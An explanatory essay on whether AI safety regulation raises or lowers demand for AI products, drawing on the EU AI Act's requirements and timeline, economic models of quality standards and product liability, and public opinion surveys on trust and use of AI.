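# Does safety regulation raise or lower demand for AI products?

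## What safety rules for AI require and what demand means

Safety regulation for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of legal rules that aim to reduce harm from AI products. Supporters argue that these rules raise demand because people use more of what they trust, while critics argue that they lower it by making products more expensive, slower to reach the market and harder to use. Both could happen at once. For example, a rule that requires suppliers of software for screening job applications to test it for bias may win over an employer who fears discrimination claims, but put off another who was satisfied with the old version at the old price.

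### Demand, adoption and trust

Demand is how much of a product people or firms would use or buy at a given price. Adoption is how much they actually use, which also depends on supply. Suppose 100 employers would buy a screening tool at €10,000 a year, and a new safety rule persuades 20 more to want it at that price. Demand has risen. But if the supplier raises the price to €13,000 to cover the cost of complying, and only 90 employers pay it, adoption has fallen. If the supplier leaves the market instead, adoption of its tool drops to zero, even though 120 employers would still buy it at €10,000. Comparing the number of users before and after a rule therefore cannot show on its own whether the rule made the product more attractive.

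The argument that safety regulation raises demand relies on the idea that many AI products are trust goods, which economists call "credence goods". Buyers cannot judge the safety or quality of a trust good well even after using it. For example, a car owner who has paid for a new gearbox often never learns whether the old one needed replacing. Software that screens job applicants poses a similar problem. The employer sees how the people it hired turned out, but not how the rejected applicants would have done, and a bias against some group may show up only in statistics on hundreds of applications. Looking inside the software may not help either. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), says on its *AI Act* page that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to assess whether the system treated someone unfairly, for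 example in hiring.

Not all AI products fit this description. A programmer can run the code that a model wrote and see whether it works. But the test may miss a security flaw, so a product that is easy to judge on one quality can still be a trust good on another.

Employers buy hiring software, but it harms applicants if it is unfair. Protecting applicants therefore raises employers' demand only if employers care about applicants, fear lawsuits from them, or expect good candidates to avoid firms whose software they distrust.

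### What each kind of rule requires

A minimum standard is the level of safety or quality that a product must legally meet to be sold. Some laws also require approval, a check that the product must pass before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act sets minimum standards for high-risk systems, meaning AI in a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit, or in a regulated product, such as a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page, the supplier of a screening tool must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep documentation, make human oversight possible, and reach adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The supplier must also run a quality management system, register the tool in a public EU database and report serious incidents. Before the first sale, the supplier must show in a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the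 requirements. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial change to the system or its purpose.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, suppliers of hiring software carry out that assessment themselves, without an outside body. The same is true in six of the other seven areas on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The exception is biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, where an outside assessor may take part. AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure in the existing product law, which in some cases also involves an outside assessor. Self-assessment matters for the trust argument because an employer who could not verify the supplier's claims before the law will still be relying on the supplier's word, now backed by legal penalties. Whether that is enough to reassure anyone is an empirical question.

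The Act also puts duties on the organisation that uses a high-risk system, the "deployer". An employer will have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the tool performs, assign a suitably equipped person to oversee it, and tell applicants that it is helping to decide about them. People can also ask for an explanation of a decision that has legal effects on them. These duties take staff time, so the employer is less willing to buy the tool at any given price. This is a fall in demand in the strict sense, and it would occur even if the supplier absorbed all its own compliance costs.

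A certification label shows that an outside body checked the product against stated criteria. To get one, a supplier has to give the certifier access to the product and pay for the work. High-risk systems in Europe will carry the CE mark, familiar from toys and electrical goods, but on hiring software it will rest on the supplier's self-assessment rather than an outside check. The mark's main purpose is trade. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 129* page, it indicates conformity so that a system can move freely within the EU's internal market. Software carries a digital version, which buyers must be able to reach easily through the interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 48 CE Marking*). An experiment that shows people a seal from an independent certifier therefore tests a stronger signal than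 the one European employers will find on hiring software.

An AI notice is a statement that a product, service or piece of content uses AI or that AI made it. It carries no information about safety. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out who has to tell whom:

- Suppliers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
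- Suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must put a machine-readable mark in the output.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes must label them visibly or audibly. The same goes for AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or an editor controls it.
- Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it.

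Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission intends these duties to build trust, but a notice could plausibly reduce it by raising a worry people did not have before. In hiring, the notice duty covers a chatbot that interviews applicants but not a program that ranks their CVs in the background. Once the high-risk rules begin, employers will have a separate duty to inform applicants about the ranking program.

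A liability rule decides who pays when a product causes harm. It need not require anything before the sale, but suppliers who expect claims may test more, buy insurance, raise the price or stay out of the market. The product becomes more attractive to buyers if the supplier must pay, because the rule then works somewhat like a warranty, but riskier to use if the employer who used it must pay. The EU's AI Act provides for fines but leaves compensation to other laws, including the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software.

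### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the main current case because one of its stated aims is to increase the use of AI. Its purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 1*, is partly to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The same sentence also lists protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation.

The European Commission argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that some AI systems create risks, which lead to legal uncertainty and a lack of trust, and that this may slow the uptake of AI by public authorities, businesses and citizens. It adds that the European market could fragment if each member state wrote its own rules. A single rulebook could raise adoption even if buyers trusted AI no more than before, because a supplier could prepare once and sell in every member state. A rise in adoption after the AI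 Act would therefore not be enough to show which part of the argument was right.

The Act sorts AI systems into four classes. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work (with exceptions for medical and safety reasons). High-risk systems are legal but subject to the duties described above. Chatbots, deepfakes and similar systems need notices. Everything else can be sold without meeting any requirement under the Act, and an estimate from the time of the original proposal put this last group at 85% of all systems. That figure predates the spread of ChatGPT, so it is a rough guide at best. Still, most AI products face few or no requirements under this law, so a study of "AI regulation" and "AI use" in general may mostly cover products that the law doesn't regulate.

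An AI tool's risk class depends on its purpose, so tools used in the same hiring process can fall into different classes. In the worked examples of the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, a tool that scores or shortlists applicants is high-risk, even when a recruiter can override it, and so is one that decides which social media users see a job advertisement. A program that schedules interviews, or only organises CVs into a searchable database, is exempt because it does narrow procedural work. A tool that helps jobseekers improve their CVs is outside the category. An employer could therefore drop the ranking tool, keep the scheduler, and still report in a survey that it uses AI in recruitment.

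The Act places separate duties on suppliers of general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many different applications. They must document the model, pass information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations pose "systemic" risks, and their suppliers must also evaluate and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The maker of a screening tool may never train a general-purpose model but may well build on one, in which case it needs the supplier's documentation to meet its own obligations.

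These duties start at different times. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
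| 2 August 2025 | Duties for suppliers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking for generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit |
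| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus set the last two dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the high-risk duties for hiring tools were due on 2 August. The duties were postponed mostly for practical reasons. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for writing technical standards, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The standards specify what "adequate" accuracy or oversight means, and a supplier who follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European Union acknowledged in the Omnibus that these delays made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Critics of the Act can fairly cite that admission, but it concerns the cost of complying without standards, which may differ a good deal from the cost of complying with them.

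The law firm Morgan Lewis advised clients in *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) to treat the change more as extra time than as a relaxation. That is broadly right for hiring software. Some duties did get lighter. Somewhat larger companies can now use the simplified documentation that the Act already allowed small and medium-sized ones, and firms now have to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

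One transitional rule matters for measuring the Act's effects. A supplier that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. In 2028, an employer may therefore be choosing between an older screening tool that is exempt from the duties and a newer one that must meet them. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to launch products before the duties begin and delay redesigning them. Because suppliers update software so often, the rule's effect will depend heavily on what counts as a significant change.

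As of December 2026, no employer has bought a screening tool under the Act's high-risk duties, so data gathered so far cannot show how buyers respond to a tool that meets the high-risk standard. The Act can already have effects, though, because the bans, the model rules and the notices are in operation, and firms may already be reacting to what they expect.

### Three outcomes

The evidence on whether safety rules help or hurt AI measures three different things. Consumer demand is what people want for themselves, which researchers study by asking them or by observing what they choose and pay. Business adoption is whether firms use AI, usually as they report it in surveys. It depends on prices, staff skills and the products available, as well as on what firms want. Product availability is which products suppliers offer in a given place, when they offer them, and which features they enable.

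A single rule can affect users, buyers and suppliers differently. A bias-testing requirement might make jobseekers more willing to use a recruitment platform, have no effect on most employers' interest in it, and lead a small foreign supplier not to sell in Europe. The rule would look like a success for demand if we considered only the jobseekers, and like a failure if we counted only the products on sale. The supplier's absence would be a loss to an employer who wanted its tool, but it would not mean that the employer had stopped wanting it.

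## When a safety rule raises or lowers demand in theory

The economic case for safety rules goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), Akerlof's paper about used cars. Akerlof showed that when sellers know how good their products are and buyers do not, buyers may stop buying altogether, even if every product on the market is worth more to them than to its owner.

### Why buyers who cannot judge quality may not buy

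In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, so will sell a car of quality 1 for any price above 1. Buyers value a car at 1.5 times its quality. If everyone could see the quality of each car, buyers with enough money would buy them all.

Now suppose buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1 for it. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then won't sell. At a price of 0.6, the average quality is 0.3 and the average car is worth 0.45. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars sell.

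A minimum quality standard can restart this market even if no car improves. Akerlof did not work out this case, but it follows from the same numbers. Suppose the law bans the sale of cars below quality 0.5. At a price of 1.5, the owners of all legal cars up to quality 1.5 will sell. The average quality of those cars is 1, which is worth 1.5 to buyers, so they pay. Half of all cars are sold, where none were before. With a floor of two-thirds, every legal car can sell, and legal cars make up two-thirds of the total. If the floor rises to 1.5, only a quarter of the cars are still legal, and sales fall again.

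The collapse depends on sellers knowing more than buyers. Akerlof noted that if both sides are equally ignorant, trade continues at a price that reflects the quality they expect. Some AI products may fit that case better. For example, a supplier that has never tested its screening tool for bias knows little more about the bias than the employer buying it. The tool may be unfair, but the employer has no reason to suspect the supplier of hiding anything. A rule that made the supplier test the tool and keep the results private would create the gap in knowledge that causes the collapse.

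Markets also have their own remedies. Akerlof listed guarantees and brand names alongside licensing. A brand reassures buyers partly because disappointed customers can stop buying it. This works less well for trust goods, because customers may never discover the faults. Guarantees have a similar weakness, since an employer can't claim under a warranty for a bias that nobody has detected. The argument for an outside check is therefore stronger for trust goods than for used cars, which owners learn about by driving.

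### What a minimum standard does to buyers and prices

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, showed that quality tends to deteriorate in markets of this kind generally, and that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases, though they are not usually the best possible solution. A standard removes bad suppliers, who hold down the price that good ones can charge, but it also removes cheap products that would have suited some buyers. According to a summary of Leland's model on the blog Healthcare Economist, this trade-off is more favorable where quality costs little to provide, and certification, which informs buyers without banning anything, would probably do better still.

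Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standards will probably set them too high. This matters for the technical standards that CEN and CENELEC write for the AI Act. If large suppliers dominate the drafting, they have a reason to favour requirements they already meet and smaller rivals do not.

Some of Leland's results depend on suppliers' opportunity cost, which is what they give up by selling in the market. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that the lemons problem is general and that a standard may or may not help. But Metzger found that when opportunity costs are decreasing, suppliers do not generally provide too little quality and licensing is not always desirable. Showing that buyers can't judge an AI product therefore doesn't show that a standard would help.

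Even a good standard does not help all buyers. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, analysed rules that set a minimum amount of training for professionals. These rules regulate what goes into a service, much as the AI Act requires suppliers to manage risks and keep documentation. Buyers who value quality highly tend to gain from them at the expense of buyers who do not. For example, a large employer that fears discrimination claims may be willing to pay extra for a well-documented screening tool, while a café that hires two people a year gets little for the extra money.

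In Shapiro's model, licensing may raise the combined gains of buyers and sellers if buyers cannot observe how much a professional has invested in training. It leaves some people worse off and nobody better off if buyers can observe that investment. Certification can also leave everyone worse off than having no rule, because professionals may train more than is useful just to stand out.

A standard can also bring in buyers by increasing price competition, without changing how much anyone trusts the product. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied an industry in which better quality has a fixed cost, buyers can see quality, and firms compete on both quality and price. These firms soften price competition by offering different levels of quality. A standard forces the low-quality firm to improve its product, which brings it closer in quality to its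 rival's. The high-quality firm improves its own product in response, but the standard still limits the quality gap, so the firms compete harder on price.

Suppose, as an invented example, that buyers differ in what they would pay for each unit of quality, from €0 to €100, and that an extra copy costs nothing to make. A basic tool has quality 1 and a better one has quality 4. If each firm chooses its best price given the other's, the tools cost €20 and €160, and 80% of buyers get one. A standard then raises the basic tool's quality to 2, and the maker of the better tool responds by raising its quality to 4.5. The new prices are about €31 and €141, and 84% of buyers get a tool, because the basic one is twice as good but costs less than twice as much.

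All consumers end up better off in Ronnen's model, but that result depends heavily on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, assumed that firms compete over how much to sell instead of over price, and found that a mildly restrictive standard always reduces total welfare. Price competition seems more natural for software, since a supplier can serve another customer at little cost, but an AI service short of computing capacity may be closer to Valletti's case.

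### A model of one purchase

Trust and price both matter to a buyer, and a simple model can put them on the same scale. Suppose that an AI assistant for preparing tax returns costs p. The buyer believes that there is a chance b of a serious mistake, which would cost the buyer L. If the assistant is worth v to the buyer when nothing goes wrong, the buyer buys if

v ≥ p + bL.

The right-hand side is the effective price, which is what the buyer pays (p) plus the loss the buyer expects (bL). A safety rule can lower bL by making a mistake seem less likely, and can raise p by adding to the supplier's costs. Demand in the strict sense rises whenever bL falls, but the number of buyers rises only if bL falls by more than p rises. When people say that regulation raises demand, they usually mean that safety rules increase the use of AI, which requires the second, harder condition.

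Suppose v is spread evenly from €0 to €100 across the population, the price is €20, and a mistake causes a loss of €200. Cautious buyers believe the chance of a mistake is 0.15. Their effective price is 20 + 0.15 × 200 = €50, so half of them buy. A new standard lowers their estimate of the chance to 0.10, and the price goes up by €4. Their effective price falls to 24 + 0.10 × 200 = €44, so 56% buy.

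Confident buyers believe from the start that the chance is only 0.05. Their effective price is €30, and 70% of them buy. If the standard leaves their belief unchanged, their effective price rises by €4 and the share who buy falls to 66%. The rule raises sales to worried buyers and lowers sales to confident ones, so its overall effect depends on how many buyers were worried to begin with.

A rule might also alarm people who had not thought about the risk. If publicity around the standard raises confident buyers' estimate of the risk from 0.05 to 0.10, their effective price rises to €44 and the share who buy drops from 70% to 56%. Only four of those 14 percentage points come from the product's higher price, and the other ten come from the higher risk estimate.

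In this model, safety affects sales only through what buyers believe. A standard that makes the assistant much safer will lose customers if it raises the price and nobody notices the improvement. A rule that convinces buyers the assistant is safer will gain customers even if it changes nothing in the product. The model leaves out some practical effects. Many people dislike risk and would pay more than bL to avoid a large loss, which makes a convincing rule more valuable to them. A rule can also lower v, for instance if it makes the assistant refuse questions it used to answer. And the staff time employers spend on the AI Act's duties discourages buying in the same way as a higher price.

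### When liability brings buyers in

Liability changes the price and the buyer's expected loss together. Suppose that the supplier must fully compensate buyers for any harm. Buyers can then ignore bL, because they will get the money back. But the supplier now expects to pay πL on each sale, where π is the true chance of harm. In a competitive market with constant unit costs, the price rises by the full amount of such a cost, as the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* explains for the cost of making products safer. With this full pass-through, the effective price goes from p + bL to p + πL. It falls by

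(b − π)L.

This is positive if b is greater than π and negative if b is smaller. Liability therefore increases sales when buyers overestimate the risk and reduces them when buyers underestimate it.

If the true risk of a mistake is 0.10, the price of the tax assistant rises by €20, to €40. Cautious buyers had been acting as if the assistant cost €50, so the share of them who buy rises from 50% to 60%. Confident buyers had been acting as if it cost €30, so their share falls from 70% to 60%. Both groups now buy at the same rate because they no longer need to judge the risk. If courts award only half of each loss, the price increase and the reduction in buyers' expected losses are both half as large, so demand in each group still moves in the same direction.

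Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, use a similar example, a widget that costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average. With liability, the price is $11. The widget then seems cheaper to buyers who expected $1.50 of harm and thought of it as costing $11.50, but more expensive to those who expected $0.75 of harm and thought of it as costing $10.75.

If buyers know the true risk, b equals π and liability makes no difference to sales. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, show that without litigation costs, output is also the same under every liability rule in a more general model where firms choose how careful to be. Informed buyers subtract the harm they expect from what they will pay, so the supplier bears the cost of the harm through a lower price even when it isn't liable.

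Daughety and Reinganum list the assumptions behind this result, and several of them do not hold for AI products. Buyers must be able to see how careful the supplier was, and a court must be able to verify it afterwards, but buyers of trust goods cannot see it. The supplier and the buyer must know the same amount about the risk before the sale, and the supplier must not learn anything privately after it, but AI suppliers often learn about faults from logs and complaints. The cost of care must also grow in proportion to the number of units sold, but most of the work of testing and documenting software costs the same for ten customers as for ten thousand.

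Polinsky and Shavell also suppose that litigation costs the maker and the buyer $0.40 each per widget, on top of the $1 of harm. This brings the effective price to $11.80, which is more than even the worried buyers thought they were paying ($11.50). In the same proportion, litigation would raise the effective price of the tax assistant by €16, to €56. Only 44% of each group would buy it, and liability would increase sales only among people who put the risk above 0.18, nearly twice its true level.

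Suppliers may instead absorb part of the cost. If they pass on only half of the €20, the price is €30 and 70% of both groups buy. Cautious buyers gain even more than under full pass-through, and confident buyers are no worse off than before. But suppliers earn less on each sale, and some may leave the market.

| Case | Cautious buyers (believe 0.15) who buy | Confident buyers (believe 0.05) who buy |
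|---|---|---|
| No rule, price €20 | 50% | 70% |
| Standard adds €4; cautious buyers now believe 0.10 | 56% | 66% |
| Full liability, full pass-through, true risk 0.10 | 60% | 60% |
| The same, with suppliers absorbing half the cost | 70% | 70% |
| Full liability, full pass-through, €16 of litigation costs | 44% | 44% |

All this applies to harm that falls on the buyer. If a biased screening tool harms job applicants, the law might give them the right to sue its supplier. If employers would not otherwise have faced those claims, they pay a higher price and get nothing in return, so sales to them fall whatever they believe about the risk. If the law instead moves existing liability from the employer to the supplier, the employer is in the same position as the buyer of the tax assistant.

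### Small suppliers and unlabelled rivals

Compliance costs that do not depend on sales are hardest for small suppliers to recover. Suppose it costs €300,000 to document and assess a screening tool. A supplier with 1,000 customers can recover that by charging each €300 more, but one with 30 customers has to charge each €10,000 more, which doubles the price of a €10,000 licence. If the two tools are similar, employers won't pay the higher price, and the small supplier leaves the market.

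When a supplier leaves the market, the others face less competition. In the tax assistant example, if departures allowed the remaining suppliers to add €12 to the price instead of €4, the effective price for cautious buyers would be 32 + 20 = €52. The share who buy would fall from 50% to 48%, even though the standard had reassured them as intended.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2018) take this argument furthest, with a model of a market for a scarce skill in which some sellers are charlatans who do not deliver what they promise. Standards and disclosure rules both drive the charlatans out but leave consumers worse off, because the remaining sellers face less competition. Those sellers gain, so Berk and van Binsbergen suspect that the rules in such markets serve producers. The argument probably applies less strongly to software than to surgeons or fund managers, since a good software supplier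 can sell more copies when a bad one leaves. It applies better to the specialists who test and certify AI systems, because they may well be scarce.

Berk and van Binsbergen's result differs from Ronnen's mainly in whether competition rises or falls. In Ronnen's model, firms stay in the market and compete more closely, while in Berk and van Binsbergen's, consumers are worse off because sellers leave. Ronnen's outcome is more likely when a standard's fixed cost is small relative to a typical supplier's sales.

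A voluntary certification label can take customers away from suppliers that go without one, even though it bans nothing. Suppose that half of all tax assistants have a risk of 0.05 and the other half 0.15. Buyers who cannot tell them apart assume a risk of 0.10 for all of them, so an assistant priced at €20 has an effective price of €40. If a trustworthy certifier then labels the safer half, the effective price falls to €30 for labelled assistants and rises to €50 for unlabelled ones, although no product has changed. At equal prices, every buyer chooses a labelled assistant. To compete, the supplier of an unlabelled one would have to cut its price by €20, to zero. The share of people who buy an assistant rises from 60% to 70%, provided that labelled suppliers can serve everyone at the old price.

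With many levels of safety, the process can continue in steps. Once the safest suppliers have proved their quality, buyers think less of the rest, which gives the next safest a reason to prove theirs, until only the least safe stay silent. Economists call this the full disclosure principle, and an MIT economics lecture presents it as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's lemons principle. It holds only if proof is cheap and believable and buyers notice when it is missing. If certification is expensive, a small but safe supplier may go without a label, and buyers will wrongly assume it is dangerous. Experiments have tested whether people react to labels on AI products at all.

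The CE mark on high-risk systems will work differently because it is compulsory. From December 2027, most lawful screening tools without the mark will be older designs that the transitional rule exempts. An employer may be wrong to treat a missing mark as a sign of danger, since it mainly indicates when the tool came onto the market.

### Whether anyone enforces the rule

A rule that nobody enforces gives buyers little reason to change their beliefs. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) built a game-theoretic model in *Trust AI Regulation?* to study when enforcement and trust can support each other. The model has three groups. Users adopt an AI system or do without it. Companies build it safely, at an extra cost, or unsafely. Regulators pay to enforce the rules or save the money. Members of each group gradually copy whoever in that group is doing best, so the model can show which behaviour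 spreads.

Users get a benefit of 4 from a safe system. From an unsafe one they get a smaller benefit or, if the risk is high, a loss. Regulators receive funding only if users adopt. In the basic version, this doesn't encourage enforcement, because users decide whether to adopt without looking at what the regulator does, so a regulator that skips enforcement gets the same funding for less work. Regulators stop enforcing, and then companies stop building safely, however severe the penalty on paper. Users still adopt if even unsafe AI is better than nothing; otherwise they don't.

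Alalawi and colleagues then tried two changes. One was to reward regulators for catching unsafe companies. This produced some safe development and some trust, but only if the technology was not too risky for users. Even then, once most companies were building safely, regulators had few offenders to catch, so they relaxed and unsafe development returned.

The other change let users see the regulator's record and adopt only if it was good. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its users and its funding. If everyone behaves this way and companies build safely, enforcement brings in funding of 4. In simulations where enforcement cost 0.5, trust, safe development and enforcement all spread, even for high-risk technology. Where it cost 5, enforcement was not worth it. Nobody adopted high-risk technology, and adoption of low-risk technology fell because careful users refused products that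 would have benefited them even without enforcement.

These results come from simulations with chosen numbers and no data on real users. The model also has no prices, and users cannot choose between competing products. Its funding assumption fits a private certifier funded by fees better than a public authority with a fixed budget. Still, the argument about information is plausible, and it matters for hiring software in Europe, where suppliers assess themselves. Employers have much more reason to trust the next tool if they see authorities checking those assessments and fining suppliers for false ones than if they know only that the law exists.

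In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later model by many of the same researchers, users can also check the companies directly. Users can deal with the same company repeatedly, and trust means checking less often. The model has three long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that many people use, and safe AI that many people use. The safe outcome requires a penalty for unsafe AI that exceeds the extra cost of safety, and checking that is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. If users trust completely and never check, unsafe products can spread, so wide adoption alone is poor evidence that safety rules are working.

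### When lower sales are a success

A product can sell well because buyers underestimate how dangerous it is. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, someone who values a widget at $10.85 and expects $0.75 of harm will buy it for $10. The harm actually averages $1, so the full cost is $11 and the buyer loses $0.15 on average. Liability raises the price to $11, which prevents the purchase and spares the buyer that loss.

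The same is true of the confident buyers of the tax assistant. Its true cost is €40 when the risk is 0.10, but they buy it if they value it at €30 or more. The 10% of them who value it at between €30 and €40 would be better off without it, and they are the ones who stop buying under liability without litigation costs. Among cautious buyers, liability brings in those who value the assistant at between €40 and €50, who would have benefited from it but weren't buying it. So the best outcome for both groups is that 60% buy, although this means fewer sales to confident buyers.

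A standard can make every buyer better off and still reduce sales. Suppose it cuts the true risk from 0.10 to 0.05 and adds €4 to the price. The true cost of the assistant falls from €40 to €34. Confident buyers, who already believed the risk was 0.05, notice only the higher price, and the share who buy falls from 70% to 66%. Those who still buy are €6 better off. Those who stop valued the assistant at €30 to €34, so they had been losing €6 to €10 on it without knowing.

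Higher sales can also be a failure. Suppose a seal adds €4 to the price and convinces cautious buyers that the risk is 0.05 when it is still 0.10. The share who buy rises from 50% to 66%. But the assistant's true cost is now €44, and everyone who values it at less than that loses by buying it.

Lost sales can also do harm, because litigation costs discourage people who would have benefited, such as a buyer who values the widget at $11.50 when its effective price is $11.80. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that this harm outweighs the benefit of correcting buyers' beliefs unless buyers think the risk is less than half or more than twice its true size. The best liability rule also depends on market power. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1982) studies buyers who underestimate the harm from a product. In a competitive market, full liability,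 which makes the producer pay for all harm, leads to the right level of both safety and sales. But a producer with market power already sells too little, and full liability reduces its sales further because buyers' optimism no longer raises demand. If the producer's market power is great enough, a weaker liability rule, or none, may be better.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, found that even the best-chosen minimum standard generally excludes products that some consumers would like to buy. A standard is therefore worth having only if others gain more than those consumers lose. The people who gain may not be buyers. For example, an employer may be satisfied with a cheap screening tool that wrongly rejects older applicants, because it fills the vacancies and nobody sues. If a standard drives that tool off the market, the employer loses a product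 it wanted, and the applicants are considered fairly.

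## What people say in opinion surveys

The more people are worried about AI, the more buyers a safety rule can win by reassuring them. Opinion surveys can measure directly how many people are worried, but they are less good at predicting how people will respond to a rule, because respondents pay nothing, risk nothing and often have no particular rule in mind.

### How many people want regulation

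The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, who answered online between November 2024 and January 2025. Many of the questions were about one type of AI, picked at random for each person: generative AI such as ChatGPT, AI in healthcare, AI for hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Overall, 70% agreed that regulation was needed and 17% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 48% in India to 86% in Finland. Only 43% thought their country's existing rules and safeguards were adequate.

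Support can look even stronger when the question mentions safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, polled 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. Parker (2025) reports in *Great (public) expectations* that 89% agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until someone has proved them safe, "even if this slows things down". Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. Parker works at the institute and argues for stricter regulation, but the majority is too large for that to matter much. A bigger problem is that people tend to agree with survey statements, and respondents did not have to name a product they would be willing to wait for.

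When people have to choose between two options, the answers are closer. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes several such results. In an Ipsos survey for Google, 58% preferred using AI to advance science, medicine and other fields, while 41% preferred protecting affected industries through regulation. Because the question was about protecting industries rather than users, the result is weak evidence of what people think about safety rules. In a more relevant survey across all 50 US states, 41% said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far, but about a third were unsure.

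### Whether rules would change people's minds

Gillespie and colleagues asked people whether they "would be more willing to trust an AI system" under each of eight conditions. Of those surveyed, 84% said they would if "laws, regulations or policies" governed responsible use. The lowest figure was 74%, for assurance of the system by an independent third party. The other six conditions, such as human intervention and a right to opt out of data use, drew between 82% and 86%.

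The similar scores suggest that people like protection of any kind, but they don't show how much any one protection would change people's behavior. The figures include people who only "somewhat" agreed, and the item on laws also mentioned policies, which could include a company's own. The survey attached no price to any of the conditions. The low score for third-party assurance doesn't fit well with the argument that trust goods especially need an outside check, though people may have wondered who the third party would be.

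The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort with* (2025) reports a survey that asked about comfort with AI instead of trust. Of 3,513 UK residents, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. The sample was good because it came from a panel based on random sampling, whose members answered in November 2024, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* Modhvadia's *How do people feel about AI?* notes that the earlier survey left out Northern Ireland, but only about 3% of the UK's population lives there, so this can explain at most about one point of the ten-point rise.

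Comfort with AI is different from demand for it. The survey asked about AI in policing, healthcare and finance, where organisations often use AI on people who did not choose it. Someone may feel better about a bank's loan software after a new law without wanting to use more AI.

The reasons people give for not using AI are better evidence about demand. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 27% of employees never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said it wasn't helpful or required for their job, and only 12%, or about 3% of all employees, said they didn't trust it. Distrust ranked among the top three reasons in several rich countries, including the US, Australia and Sweden, but even there only 15–20% of non-users mentioned it. If these answers are accurate, a rule that removed all distrust would lead few non-users to start using AI at work.

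The true effect could be larger. People who already use AI to draft emails may avoid it for contracts because they don't trust it, and the question didn't cover them. Another 14% of non-users said their employer had not approved or allowed AI tools, and a law might change that if employers are worried about legal risk. Professionals may also be more cautious than other employees. Parker cites a study by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust in which a large majority of family doctors saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to adopting AI.

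### Why people use AI they do not trust

The best-known finding in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues is that 54% of people are wary of trusting AI, yet 66% use it regularly. The wary group includes the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling to trust AI, and the regular users include people who use it once every few months. Only 35% were unwilling to trust AI and 34% rarely or never used it, so these two groups could be nearly the same people.

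Still, some of the gap is real. Since 46% were willing to trust AI and 66% used it, at least 20% must have used it without being willing to trust it. In Finland, 25% were willing to trust AI and 55% used it regularly, so the figure there was at least 30%. (Some of these people may have been thinking of hiring software when they answered about trust and of ChatGPT when they answered about use.)

Trust and use have also moved in opposite directions. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and again two years later. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Meanwhile, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. The products had become far more useful and easier to get, which evidently outweighed the loss of trust.

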